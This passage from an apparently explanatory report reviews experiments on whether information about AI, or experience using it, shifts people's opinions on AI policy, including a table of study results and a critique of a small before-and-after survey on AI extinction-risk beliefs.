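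### Does informing people change their views?

Several experiments, including work by Battiston and colleagues, have tested whether information about AI, or experience of it, changes opinions. UC Merced's *People Don’t Worry About Losing Jobs to AI* (2025) reports that Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang tested the effect of forecasts of when AI would arrive. Margalit and Raviv studied people doing paid online tasks. Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia had people use generative AI directly in *Rage Against the Machine?* (2024).

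| Experiment | Participants | What they read or did | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Battiston and colleagues | 11,418 people in three countries, late 2024 | Read a fictitious politician's statement about AI and automation | Support for intervention rose 6.7 points after a pessimistic statement and fell 2.6 after an optimistic one |
| Menon and Zhang | 2,440 US adults, March 2024 | Read that job-threatening AI would arrive in 2026, 2030 or 2060 | Slightly more worry about jobs, but little change in support for policies |
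| Margalit and Raviv | About 1,500 US workers, 2023 | Read and rated expert comments about AI | Support for using AI to target illegal construction rose 12 points after mostly positive comments and fell 8 after mostly negative ones |
| Haslberger and colleagues | 1,041 UK adults of working age | Used generative AI | No increase in perceived risk, more positive attitudes to AI and more support for progressive social policy |

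Most of these effects are small. The 12-point shift is one of the largest that Margalit and Raviv found in any policy area, and the comments had little effect on views about using AI to grant parole. The workers gave their final answers several days after reading the comments, so the effect was not just momentary. But when Battiston and colleagues surveyed 2,991 of their respondents again about two months later, the differences between the groups had disappeared.

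Making the threat sound closer doesn't seem to work either. In Menon and Zhang's experiment, only the 2060 date significantly raised worry about job loss, perhaps because people found it more believable than 2026 or 2030. In another experiment, reported in *Self-interest and preferences for the regulation of artificial intelligence*, giving people news about technology's effect on jobs changed average support for regulation only modestly.

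Experience can change behaviour without changing opinions. Margalit and Raviv told workers, at random, that an algorithm or a person had assigned their task. Those told it was an algorithm put in less effort, but their views on using AI in public policy stayed the same. Using a product may therefore teach people how to handle it without leading them to think about how governments should use or regulate it.

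The closest thing to a demonstration was a 2025 experiment by Anelli and colleagues, which Battiston and colleagues summarise. Workers watched videos of language models performing the most frequent core task in their own occupation. The videos affected support for measures that restrict technology, such as AI regulation and a tax on automation, but not support for traditional redistribution. This suggests that seeing AI do their own work can affect people's policy views, at least on policies directly about technology.

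Public talks may have larger effects, but the evidence is weak. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (Kestin and Soares, 2026) surveyed 89 people before and after a talk at Harvard. Their average estimate of the chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent loss of power rose from 50.5% to 56.9%. Among the 15 who had heard only a little about the subject, it rose by 12 percentage points. But the audience had chosen to attend, there was no comparison group, and Soares both gave the talk and co-wrote the study. *Effective AI Outreach* (Wilson) also reports that short explanations raised concern about AI among 100 people, but Wilson was already campaigning for more outreach.

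These experiments measured opinions about AI, not whether people understood agents, and none showed people an agent completing a whole task. Someone could learn exactly what an agent does and still want the same laws, so a small change in opinion doesn't mean they learned little. To test understanding directly, researchers could show half of a group a recording of an agent rebooking a flight, then ask everyone which of several requests would cost the traveller money.
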